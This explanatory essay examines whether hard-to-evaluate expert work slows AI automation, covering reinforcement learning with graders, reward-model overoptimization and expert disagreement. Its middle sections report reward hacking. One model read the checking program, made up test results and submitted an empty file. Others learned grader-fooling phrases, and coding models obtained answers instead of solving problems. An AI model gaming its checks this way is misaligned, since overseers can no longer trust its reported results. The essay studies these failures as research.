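# Does the difficulty of evaluating expert work slow its automation?

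## What makes professional work hard to grade

AI systems have improved fastest at mathematics and programming, and more slowly at strategic and creative work. One common explanation is that some work is hard to evaluate. Tests can show within seconds whether a program works, but nobody can find out that quickly, or perhaps at all, whether a manufacturer was right to expand into Brazil. Many forecasters infer that such strategic advice will take longer to automate, as will legal advice, medical diagnosis and the choice of research directions.

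### Two routes from hard grading to slow automation

Difficulty in grading work could slow its automation for two reasons, and one may apply where the other doesn't. The first concerns how models learn to do the work. Developers now improve language models largely through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely, which requires a way to tell success from failure. The policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that if a person must check every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay for, and harder tasks need more specialised checkers, who are scarcer. Where a machine can do the checking, computing power becomes the main limit. On this view, AI learns slowly wherever nobody can build a good automatic check.

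Difficulty in evaluating work can slow automation by limiting trust. An AI system may already do the work well, but if nobody can confirm that, clients and employers will keep paying people whose record they know. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) argues that readers of research wouldn't need an author's reputation if they had a perfect test of quality. An unqualified outsider who makes a breakthrough in mathematics can verify it, but this has historically been much harder in economics.

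Whether a task gets automated depends on whether AI can do it, whether anyone can show that it can, and whether a client, employer or regulator allows it. A model could match specialists at reading scans before any trial had shown this, and a trial could show it while the law still required a doctor's signature. Benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). On other tasks, it is hard to tell whether an AI cannot do the job or has just not been tested properly.

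Firms may also deploy machine work without verifying it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models automation with one cost for getting a machine to do a task and another for having a human verify the result. When machine work is cheap and verification is unaffordable, firms in the model deploy the work unchecked, because they keep the savings while society carries much of the risk. The model is theoretical and does not measure what firms actually do, but it shows that the trust route relies on the assumption that people will decline to use work they cannot check.

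A grader, which some writers call a "verifier", is whatever scores a piece of work: a test program, an answer key, a human expert or another AI model. Ground truth is the correct answer or real result that someone could use to check the grader. An outcome is what happens after people act on the work. For example, when a model diagnoses a suspicious mole from a photograph, the dermatologist who marks the diagnosis right or wrong is the grader, the biopsy supplies the ground truth, and the patient's health five years later is the outcome. Outcomes can serve as ground truth, but often poorly, because many things besides the work affect them. Work is gradable if a grader can score it quickly, cheaply and with little dispute. In judgment-heavy work, good and bad results are hard to tell apart on the day of delivery.

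### Six sources of difficulty

*Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI, distinguishes tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals where it is hard to check whether the goal has been met.

Experts may not share a standard for judging the work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) scores the tasks in US jobs by how feasibly AI could learn them through reinforcement learning. Its scale for verification runs from work that can be checked fully automatically, at the top, to work that only rare experts can judge and on which they disagree, such as the result of psychotherapy.

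According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), work is hard to grade when the acceptable answers depend on something the grader can't see. Having several right answers isn't a problem in itself, since a grader can accept all of them. But two clients may ask for the same indemnity clause (a promise to cover the other side's losses) when one wants to close the deal by Friday and the other fears a rare, ruinous claim. The grader can check the clause once it knows which client it is for. The paper proves that no deterministic grader can be right every time if the observable facts don't settle which answers are acceptable.

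Other work has a right answer that is expensive to establish. Toner's example is whether a certain reaction pathway will produce a certain substance, which somebody has to run an experiment to find out. By contrast, a poem written to fixed constraints has no single right answer but is easy to check. Cost is probably the easiest of the six difficulties to overcome, because a developer can buy expert hours or laboratory time if the skill is valuable enough. Work that is merely expensive to check may therefore be automated well before work with no agreed standard or no visible result.

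Lateness is harder to buy off. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, to use an example from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, but it would take years to learn whether the diet does people good. Catalini and colleagues build the delay into their formula for the cost of verification:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth emerges ÷ expert's experience

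A compiler error appears within milliseconds, while the result of a venture capital investment takes years. In the formula, this wait counts as a burden even when nobody is actively checking, because the person who approved the work remains answerable for mistakes that have not yet come to light. Experience is in the denominator because a seasoned expert can anticipate the result. That helps only if the expert's intuition is sound, which is hard to establish when results come late.

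Even a quick result can mislead, because it depends partly on luck. An expansion into Brazil may fail because the currency collapsed or succeed because a rival went bankrupt, regardless of whether the decision was sound. A lender can average out luck over thousands of similar loans, but a manufacturer enters only a handful of foreign markets, each under different conditions.

Evaluators also cannot tell from a result what the alternative would have produced. A client who settles a lawsuit never learns what the jury would have awarded, and a patient who recovers after a treatment might have recovered without it. Waiting longer or collecting more cases does not solve this problem, because even a thousand settled lawsuits contain no verdicts. Evaluators need a fair comparison group, which they can often arrange in medicine but seldom in corporate strategy.

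Finally, some criteria become unreliable once someone tries to score well on them. The number of relevant precedents in a legal memo may be a decent sign of care, as long as the lawyers writing it do not know the precedents are being counted. Training optimizes a model's score on the criterion, and the model can learn to raise that score without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. A standard that works well for judging professionals may therefore fail for grading models.

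Tasks with one obstacle to training tend to have others. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used AI models to score eight properties of each task, including verifiability, how soon and how often feedback comes, and how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting. A single underlying factor accounted for 69% of the variation in the scores, though part of that pattern may come from a model's overall assessment of a task influencing every score. Still, the market-entry decision has nearly all six difficulties, and solving one would leave the others in place.

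A task can also look ungradable when the attempts at it are poor. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested twelve models, released over about three years, on reproducing an experiment from a well-known AI safety paper. Each model made three attempts, and each attempt was scored against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed on a simple right-or-wrong judgment until GPT-5, after which most succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a grader would have found almost no difference between them, and an observer in 2023 might well have called the task unverifiable. This was a single coding-heavy task with a correct implementation to aim for, so it is weak evidence about market entry. It is still a reason to ask whether people who call a task ungradable have seen any attempts good enough to grade.

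### Wei's rule and where it came from

Wei gave the training route its best-known formulation in 2025. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the task's verifiability, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
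2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: a grader can rank solutions by quality, beyond passing or failing them.

The properties on the list matter because a neural network learns through many small adjustments, and it learns most when each one carries a clear signal and the next comes quickly. Wei's evidence for the rule is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that these were easy to verify. But he acknowledges that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The evidence is therefore weaker, because the benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks on which the rule could have failed. Wei also calls the relation "proportional", though nobody has put units on it. The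 rule is best read as a heuristic about where progress comes first.

Wei's more useful observation may be that tasks can be made easier to verify. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, checking each new solution takes moments. An answer key does the same for a competition problem. The work of grading is done once, in advance, and can be reused for any number of attempts. Much of the dispute is over how far professional work allows this.

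Andrej Karpathy reached a similar position in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task, such as bookkeeping or typing, was whether someone could write down the steps. With AI, he argues, the best predictor is whether someone can verify the result, because a developer can then set an objective and let training search for a program that meets it. The AI must be able to practise the task, which requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each one). Resettability is not on Wei's list, and it is missing when, for example, a lawyer can argue a given appeal only once. For unverifiable tasks, Karpathy writes, skill has to come from imitating people or from generalising from verifiable tasks, and about the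 latter he says "fingers crossed". His argument implies that the automation of strategic work will lag, but he does not say for how long.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which builds on Karpathy, sorts work by how new it is as well as by how checkable it is. An AI agent can handle a routine bug fix alone because the work is familiar and checkable. Product strategy and frontier research are neither familiar nor checkable, so a person has to both specify the work and verify it. A novel algorithm with a good set of tests falls in between. It still needs a person, because someone has to decide what to build even if the tests are perfect. If this is right, better graders would reduce human effort on new problems but not eliminate it.

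The idea is older than language models of this kind. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, listed eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning:

- well-defined inputs and outputs
- large digital sets of examples
- clear feedback, with definable goals and metrics
- no long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge or common sense
- no need to explain in detail how the system reached its decision
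- tolerance for error
- a subject that does not change quickly
- no physical dexterity

The fourth criterion is out of date, since reasoning models now train on long chains of reasoning. The third is close to Wei's rule, and the article already named psychiatric diagnosis, hiring and legal cases as fields where ground truth is hard to obtain. It also explained that ground truth matters because a system that learns by copying experts may be limited by their skill, whereas one trained on biopsy results can diagnose skin cancer from images more accurately than doctors do. Two of the criteria in the 2017 list, tolerance for error and no need for explanation, bear as much on whether people will accept a system as on whether it can learn.

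### Four tasks compared

Wei's properties separate professional tasks quite sharply. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Task | Objective truth | Speed | Scale | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a software bug | High | High, once tests exist | High | Medium | Medium: share of tests passed |
| Drafting a contract clause | Medium: lawyers agree on blunders, less on style and risk | Medium: a lawyer must read it | Low with human graders | Medium to low: a dispute may never test it | Medium |
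| Diagnosing a rare disease | High | Low for a new patient, high for a solved case | Medium: few solved cases exist | High if a definitive test exists | Medium: rank of the right answer in a list |
| Advising on market entry | Low | Very low: years | Very low | Very low | Low |

Even for a bug fix, passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the work is good enough to use. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that many AI-written fixes that passed a standard benchmark's tests would not have been merged into the main code.

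In the middle rows, the two routes present obstacles of different sizes. A developer can train a diagnostic model on closed cases, where the answer is already on file, so the training route presents only a moderate obstacle. A doctor facing a new patient has no such answer and may wait months for confirmation, so the trust route remains a full obstacle. The pattern is closer to the reverse for the contract clause. A competent lawyer can read one clause and decide whether to use it, but training might require paying lawyers to read millions of attempts, which would be far more expensive.

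### Professions mix both kinds of work

A single occupation can include both tasks that are easy to grade and tasks that depend on judgment. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell judged that a machine could learn to help lawyers pick out the relevant documents for a case, but would have a much harder time interviewing witnesses or devising a winning strategy. In medicine, they drew a similar contrast between reading images and conferring with colleagues or comforting patients. For *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) had crowdworkers apply an extended version of the criteria to the activities that make up 964 US occupations. Most occupations contained some tasks that suited machine learning, but few if any consisted only of such tasks. Scores varied far more between tasks than between occupations. They covered only technical feasibility,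 not legal, organisational or cultural factors.

The newer scores from Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, which assume present training methods and plausible advances over five years, show a similar pattern. Across the roughly 10,000 tasks that need no physical presence, verification averaged 5.2 out of 10, the second lowest of the eight properties. Variety between one instance of a task and the next scored lower, at 4.4. The same task description can cover very different work. To "prepare reports", a statistical assistant formats tables of numbers, while a chief sustainability officer weighs qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties. Across all occupations, their index correlates at 0.91 with an earlier, widely cited measure of where language models save time, but much of that is because both give low scores to physical tasks such as washing dishes. Without the physical tasks,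 the correlation falls to 0.38. The two measures then differ mostly on knowledge and creative work, where a model saves time but its output is hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate. Verification counts for only an eighth of the index, however, which may be why mental health counsellors score slightly above the median.

If employers automate the gradable parts of a job first, the work left for people is harder to assess than the whole job was. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued in 2018 that the tasks that best reveal how well someone performs tend to suit machine learning, so employers may find it increasingly difficult to judge the workers they keep.

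## How training uses a grader, and what a weak grader does

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic grader scores each of the model's attempts. These scores are the model's only information about quality, so the grader's mistakes become part of what it learns. Some mistakes only slow training, while others make the model worse the longer it trains.

### One step of training

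The Chinese company DeepSeek described the procedure in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A simple program scores each attempt. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with an answer key, and for a programming problem it runs the code against tests. Training then changes the model slightly, so that attempts like those that scored above the group's average become more likely and attempts like those below it become less likely. The cycle then repeats with the changed model.

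Grading an answer to a competition problem is easy largely because the grader has an answer key that the model doesn't. Without the key, the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* points out, checking an answer is almost as hard as solving the problem.

DeepSeek's method gives each attempt an "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards it or away from it:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

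Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

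Some researchers drop the division by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts turn out the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the division, questions the model almost always fails count for less, and the few successes on them may be especially worth learning from.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed the training procedure mathematically and found that a model improves fastest on questions it gets right about half the time. If the model never produces a correct attempt, training has nothing to reinforce.

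DeepSeek's run made 10,400 updates to the model, each based on 512 attempts, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. A person who spent one minute grading each attempt would have needed about 44 working years. The run raised the score of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students.

### Random errors

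Real graders make mistakes. Let *a* be the share of wrong attempts that a grader passes and *b* the share of correct attempts that it fails, and suppose that these errors happen purely by chance. A wrong attempt then scores *a* on average and a correct one scores 1 − *b*. With a true score of 0 for wrong and 1 for correct, this gives:

expected score = a + (1 − a − b) × true score

The first *a* raises every score equally, so it cancels when training subtracts the group mean. That leaves the factor 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that grades by coin toss.

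Suppose a poor grader has *a* = *b* = 0.25. In the group of eight attempts with two correct, it would pass three on average, and half of those passes would be mistakes. But a correct attempt is still three times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so over many groups the model becomes more likely to produce correct attempts.

The factor is now 0.5, so the signal is half as strong. On a task that the model solves half the time, the scores vary by chance as much as before. Averaging reduces chance variation only with the square root of the number of attempts, so it takes four times as many attempts to be equally sure which way to adjust the model. Rad and colleagues give a lower figure, about twice as many training steps, because they measure how long the model takes on average to improve by the same amount. Its path is more erratic, but it ends up in the same place. Random error therefore slows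 training but doesn't limit how good the model can become, as long as the factor stays above zero. Below zero, the grader tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones, and the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues saw this switch from improvement to decline, as predicted, when they trained a small model to write Python code and deliberately corrupted its scores.

Grading errors increase the number of attempts needed much more on hard tasks. By the same reasoning, a grader that passes 5% of wrong answers and never fails a correct one requires about a tenth more attempts than a perfect grader would on a task that the model solves half the time. On a task that the model solves once in a hundred tries, the grader requires about six times as many, because five out of six answers it passes are wrong.

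In most experiments, models tolerate random grading errors, but there are some large exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders. In one, a model reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with reversed scores on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct scores. It learned nothing when half the scores were reversed, which made the factor zero. But another model collapsed with 30% reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning. In a study that fixed the amount of training and penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points.

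Some of the tolerance may also be an artefact of the test. A closely related model gained 29 points on the same test when researchers trained it on correct scores, and 21 when they trained it on entirely random ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random scores. One explanation is that the related model had already seen the test questions, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from their openings. Results for that family on this test are therefore weak evidence that noisy scores are harmless.

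Even where the theory holds, the developer has to be able to keep paying for attempts, and a fourfold increase is much harder to afford when senior lawyers do the grading.

### Systematic errors

Grading errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones because a model can learn to exploit the pattern. For example, if a grader favors answers that sound confident, the model can learn to sound confident.

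Suppose a grader assesses legal memos. On questions with a clear answer, it passes 90% of correct memos and 20% of wrong ones. On questions where the authorities conflict, a correct memo has to hedge, and the grader passes only 50% of those, while it passes 70% of memos that are confident and wrong. If four in five questions are clear, and memos are equally likely to be correct on both kinds, the grader passes 82% of correct memos and 30% of wrong ones overall. Its factor, the difference between those two rates, is 0.52, which would look respectable in an audit of average accuracy. But training compares attempts at the same question, and on the unclear questions the factor is −0.2. Each round of training on those questions therefore pushes the model towards confident error, and extra attempts make that push more reliable.

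In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such patterns in a grader to see what would happen. They trained two small models, Qwen and OLMo, on sums of decimal numbers. A program can always compute the right answer to these sums, so they could track the models' real accuracy as well as the faulty grader's scores.

| Planted error | What the model learned | Real accuracy |
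|---|---|---|
| Random passes or fails | Correct arithmetic | Rose more slowly, mostly to a similar level |
| Failed correct answers in English | To answer in Chinese (Qwen) or to add words that confused the language detector (OLMo) | Rose more slowly |
| Passed answers close to the right one | To get roughly the right number | Levelled off too low |
| Passed any answer containing "Certainly" | To open with "Certainly" and then do mostly correct arithmetic | Levelled off too low |
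| Passed any answer containing "python" | To imitate computer code and make up its output | Fell almost to zero |

The English-language grader initially failed nearly every correct answer, yet it did less damage than the graders that passed wrong ones. When a grader fails good work, the model can often find another way to earn the reward, but when it passes bad work, it rewards the model for that work. Once the model could trigger a pass every time, every answer in a group got the same score regardless of its arithmetic.

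The two trigger words had such different effects because "certainly" tended to accompany sound arithmetic, while "python" came with code that the model could not run. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model showed the rewarded habit before training and whether attempts with that habit were better or worse than average. Rare, harmful habits tended to disappear, while common, harmful ones took over. Confident prose on unclear legal questions seems to be a common and harmful habit.

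The grader's initial error rate did not reliably predict how well the model turned out. In one comparison, the researchers made a lenient grader stricter, so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. The grader made fewer errors, but the model ended up worse because the remaining errors all pushed it in the same direction. Using a perfect grader at one training step in ten was enough to repair most of the damage where accuracy had levelled off, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step.

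These were small models doing sums, and the researchers chose the grader's errors. But graders with natural flaws have produced similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the grader was a language model that certain opening phrases could fool. By the end of the run, 94% of the trained model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

### Pushing too hard against an imperfect grader

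Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this kind of reversal in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before RLVR became common. They studied reward models, which are graders that learn from examples to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting human opinions throughout the experiment would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of one large "gold" reward model as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller "proxy" graders. They then optimized answers to score well on a proxy and tracked the gold score.

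They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Simple curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Roughly, α measures how much the proxy improves the answers at first, and β measures how quickly its flaws reduce that improvement. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β and reaches a height of α² ÷ 4β. Halving β would therefore double both the peak score and the distance optimization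 could go before the score began to fall. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The best-of-*n* curve, fitted on up to 1,000 answers per question, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's behaviour on answers unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were better in its training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where length helps. Under the assumptions they examined, independent random noise could not explain the fall, because it would make the gold score rise less than the proxy score but would never make it drop.

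The gold standard was also a model, so the experiment does not measure any gap between that model's scores and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

DeepSeek's engineers avoided learned graders for mathematics and programming because they had seen models exploit them in large training runs. For general requests, such as writing, they had no better option, so they used learned graders only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round of training. This short exposure coincided with large gains on two tests of how much users would like the answers, from 62% to 88% on one and from 76% to 92% on the other. A flawed grader can evidently be useful while more training against it still improves the answers. But AI models also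 judge both tests, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that the judges share with the grader.

A developer who knew where the peak was could stop training there. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score, but judgment-heavy work has no equivalent score.

### Why training records do not reveal the problem

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how a training run can look successful while the model gets worse. Suppose that 50% of attempts pass at first and 10% of those passes are wrong, so the model is correct 45% of the time. Later, 60% pass, but 40% of those passes are wrong, so the model is correct only 36% of the time. The developer's chart still shows a ten-point improvement. The problem can also compound, because wrong answers have more influence on the next update when they make up a larger share of the passes.

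Moya and colleagues also prove that no amount of monitoring can detect this from the training records alone. Everything a given grader passes might be correct, or some of it might be wrong. Training responds only to the grader's scores, so the records would show the same kinds of attempts, scores and updates in either case.

The remedy is to bring in outside information by auditing some of the answers that passed. In experiments, including one with a language model, a correction based on such audits let fewer wrong answers pass and produced more correct ones. But an audit needs a reliable way to check whether an answer is correct, and strategy consultants have nothing comparable to the additional tests a programmer can write.

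### Reward hacking in current models

Models also exploit much better graders than the ones in these experiments. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models office-style computing tasks that could be solved honestly or with a shortcut. One task asked for a machine-learning system built in five steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission and worked out that the program never opened the finished system. It then made up plausible test results and handed in an empty file.

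The models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, while DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training but relied much less on reinforcement learning, took them in 0.6% of cases. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts but doesn't prove it, because the two models differ in all of their later training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls the evidence suggestive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts in the test, so the habit is not inevitable.

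Closing the loopholes cut shortcuts by 88% without reducing the number of tasks solved. That is encouraging for software, where engineers can inspect and repair a grader. An expert's tendency to favor polished writing seems harder to fix.

Models seem to cheat more when tasks are harder. Models that almost never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly all the coding models tested from late 2026 tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, mostly on the hardest problems. Training on hard tasks has the same weakness, because when honest attempts hardly ever succeed, there are few to reward instead of shortcuts.

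### Long tasks with a single score

Even a perfect grader can't show which steps helped if it gives only one score at the end of a long task. In the standard method, every word of an attempt gets the same credit or blame. If a week-long research project succeeds despite a wasted day, training reinforces what was done that day too. If a mistake on the last day makes the project fail, training also discourages the four days of good work before it. These errors cancel out over many attempts, but the more decisions share one score, the more attempts it takes.

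Success also becomes rarer as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. Only 8% of 16-attempt groups then contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest.

Training also takes longer when each attempt takes longer. DeepSeek generated its attempts in about 650 rounds of 8,192. The attempts in a round can run in parallel, but each round needs the model improved by the previous one. If each attempt had taken a day, the run would have lasted almost two years. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation was slow, and its model did not improve greatly on its predecessor in that area. Developers have since found ways to deal with this and now train coding models on real software projects with hidden tests, as Gui describes. Engineers can run many copies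 of a program and speed up its tests, but they cannot do the same with a negotiation or a product launch.

Scoring the intermediate steps would provide more frequent feedback, but it requires a grader that can recognise a good step, and that grader can also make errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when a grader designed to assess reasoning steps supplied the reward. Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, can also give more detailed feedback. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys their growing use where no program can check the answer. Little is known about how grading errors affect training on long tasks. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the graders for such tasks, but no studies that tracked the errors through training.

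Difficulty in grading does slow training, but how much depends more on the type of error graders make than on the number of errors. If experienced lawyers make random errors when judging memos, a developer can compensate by paying for more attempts and more verdicts. But if the lawyers share a preference for confident memos, the extra training teaches the model to exploit that preference.

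## How much experts disagree, and what that does to a grader

When no program can check an answer, developers usually ask experts to check it, and experts often disagree. How much this disagreement affects training depends on whether the experts' mistakes are random or shared, and the usual measures of agreement do not distinguish between the two.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two graders give the same verdict, can be high even when the graders are not very reliable. Suppose two pathologists agree on 80% of biopsies, and each calls 80% of them benign. If they had assigned verdicts at random at the same rates, both would have said "benign" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "not benign" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would still have agreed on 68%.

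Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the two pathologists, kappa is only (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Neither raw agreement nor kappa depends on whether the graders are right, so two graders who always make the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

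### Disagreement in four professions

Joann Elmore and colleagues published the best-known study of disagreement in pathology in *JAMA* in 2015. They had 115 US pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies and compared the diagnoses with the consensus of three experts. *Progress in Medicine* (2015) highlights the contrast between the easy and hard categories. The pathologists matched the consensus on 96% of invasive cancers but on only 48% of biopsies with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. Before discussing the biopsies, the three experts had agreed unanimously on only about three-quarters of them.

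Some of this disagreement arises because individual experts are inconsistent. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists re-read biopsies they had diagnosed six months earlier. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of cases with atypia. The 53% is barely higher than the 48% match with the expert panel, which suggests that much of the disagreement about atypia comes from this inconsistency rather than from differences between schools of pathology.

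Asylum judges seem to differ in a more stable way. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) compared grant rates across US immigration courts. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* explains that when a court assigns cases at random, each judge with enough cases gets an equivalent mix. The merits of the cases cannot account for the gap under those conditions. If those two Miami judges had decided the same claims at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them.

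Grant rates also varied with the judges' backgrounds. Female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%, according to *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019), a chart of the study's figures. Judges of both sexes granted it more often if they had worked for a non-governmental organisation. These national averages are weaker evidence of disagreement than gaps within a court, because judges in different cities see different applicants.

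In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report a similar exercise at an insurance company. Underwriters independently set premiums for the same cases. The typical difference between two underwriters' premiums was 55% of their average, as when one quotes $7,250 and the other $12,750. The company's executives had expected about 10%.

The largest controlled experiments come from NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. In 2021 its organisers gave about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees, which did not know about the experiment. The committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees accepting the same share at random would have differed on 35.1%, so kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.35.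 In a similar experiment in 2014, the committees differed on 43 of 166 papers, and kappa was 0.33. In both years, each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

Many of the disputed papers in 2021 were borderline. Disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if decisions that the committee's chair had marked as open to change count as agreement. But the 23.0% figure counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, and excluding them raises it to 26.6%. The committees agreed least about the top papers. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

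More recent data show no clear improvement. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from ICLR, another AI conference, to estimate how often a second committee would have reversed a decision. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 were between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. When tested on NeurIPS, the method gave 21.9%, below the actual 26.6%, so the true ICLR figures may be higher. Having more reviewers per paper seems to help only modestly. With two instead of the usual three or four, the estimates were 23% to 30%.

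### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures expert agreement across a much wider range of work. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations with high total pay, including lawyers, nurses, accountants, film editors and property managers. These come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. A task took a professional about seven hours on average, and some took weeks.

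The published results cover 220 of these tasks. A professional from the relevant occupation saw the request and any reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work by models and a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model attempted each task three times, and three professionals graded each attempt. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

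Two professionals agreed 70.8% of the time. This figure includes partial agreement: if one grader prefers the model's work and the other calls it a tie, that counts as half an agreement.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues explain in the later conference version that the grader used rubrics experts had written and reviewed. If verdicts split evenly, a coin toss would agree with a professional about half the time, so professionals beat chance by 21 points and the grader by 16, or about three-quarters as much. The grader did worse on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favor their own answers. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they required internet access.

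Expert disagreement makes it harder to say what counts as a failure. When GPT-5 lost a comparison with a human's work, OpenAI asked other professionals how bad GPT-5's version was. In 23% of the ratings, they thought it was better than the human's. They most often called it acceptable but weaker, and in about 29% of the ratings they called it bad or catastrophic.

The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 later reached parity, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), and OpenAI's 2026 slides for *GDPval* put the top model at roughly 74%.

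The agreement figures are older, since the conference version repeats those from 2025 and the text of the slides gives no new ones. Both humans and the automated grader agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from an expert's. Agreement probably fell as models approached parity with experts, and may have risen again if the best models now clearly beat them.

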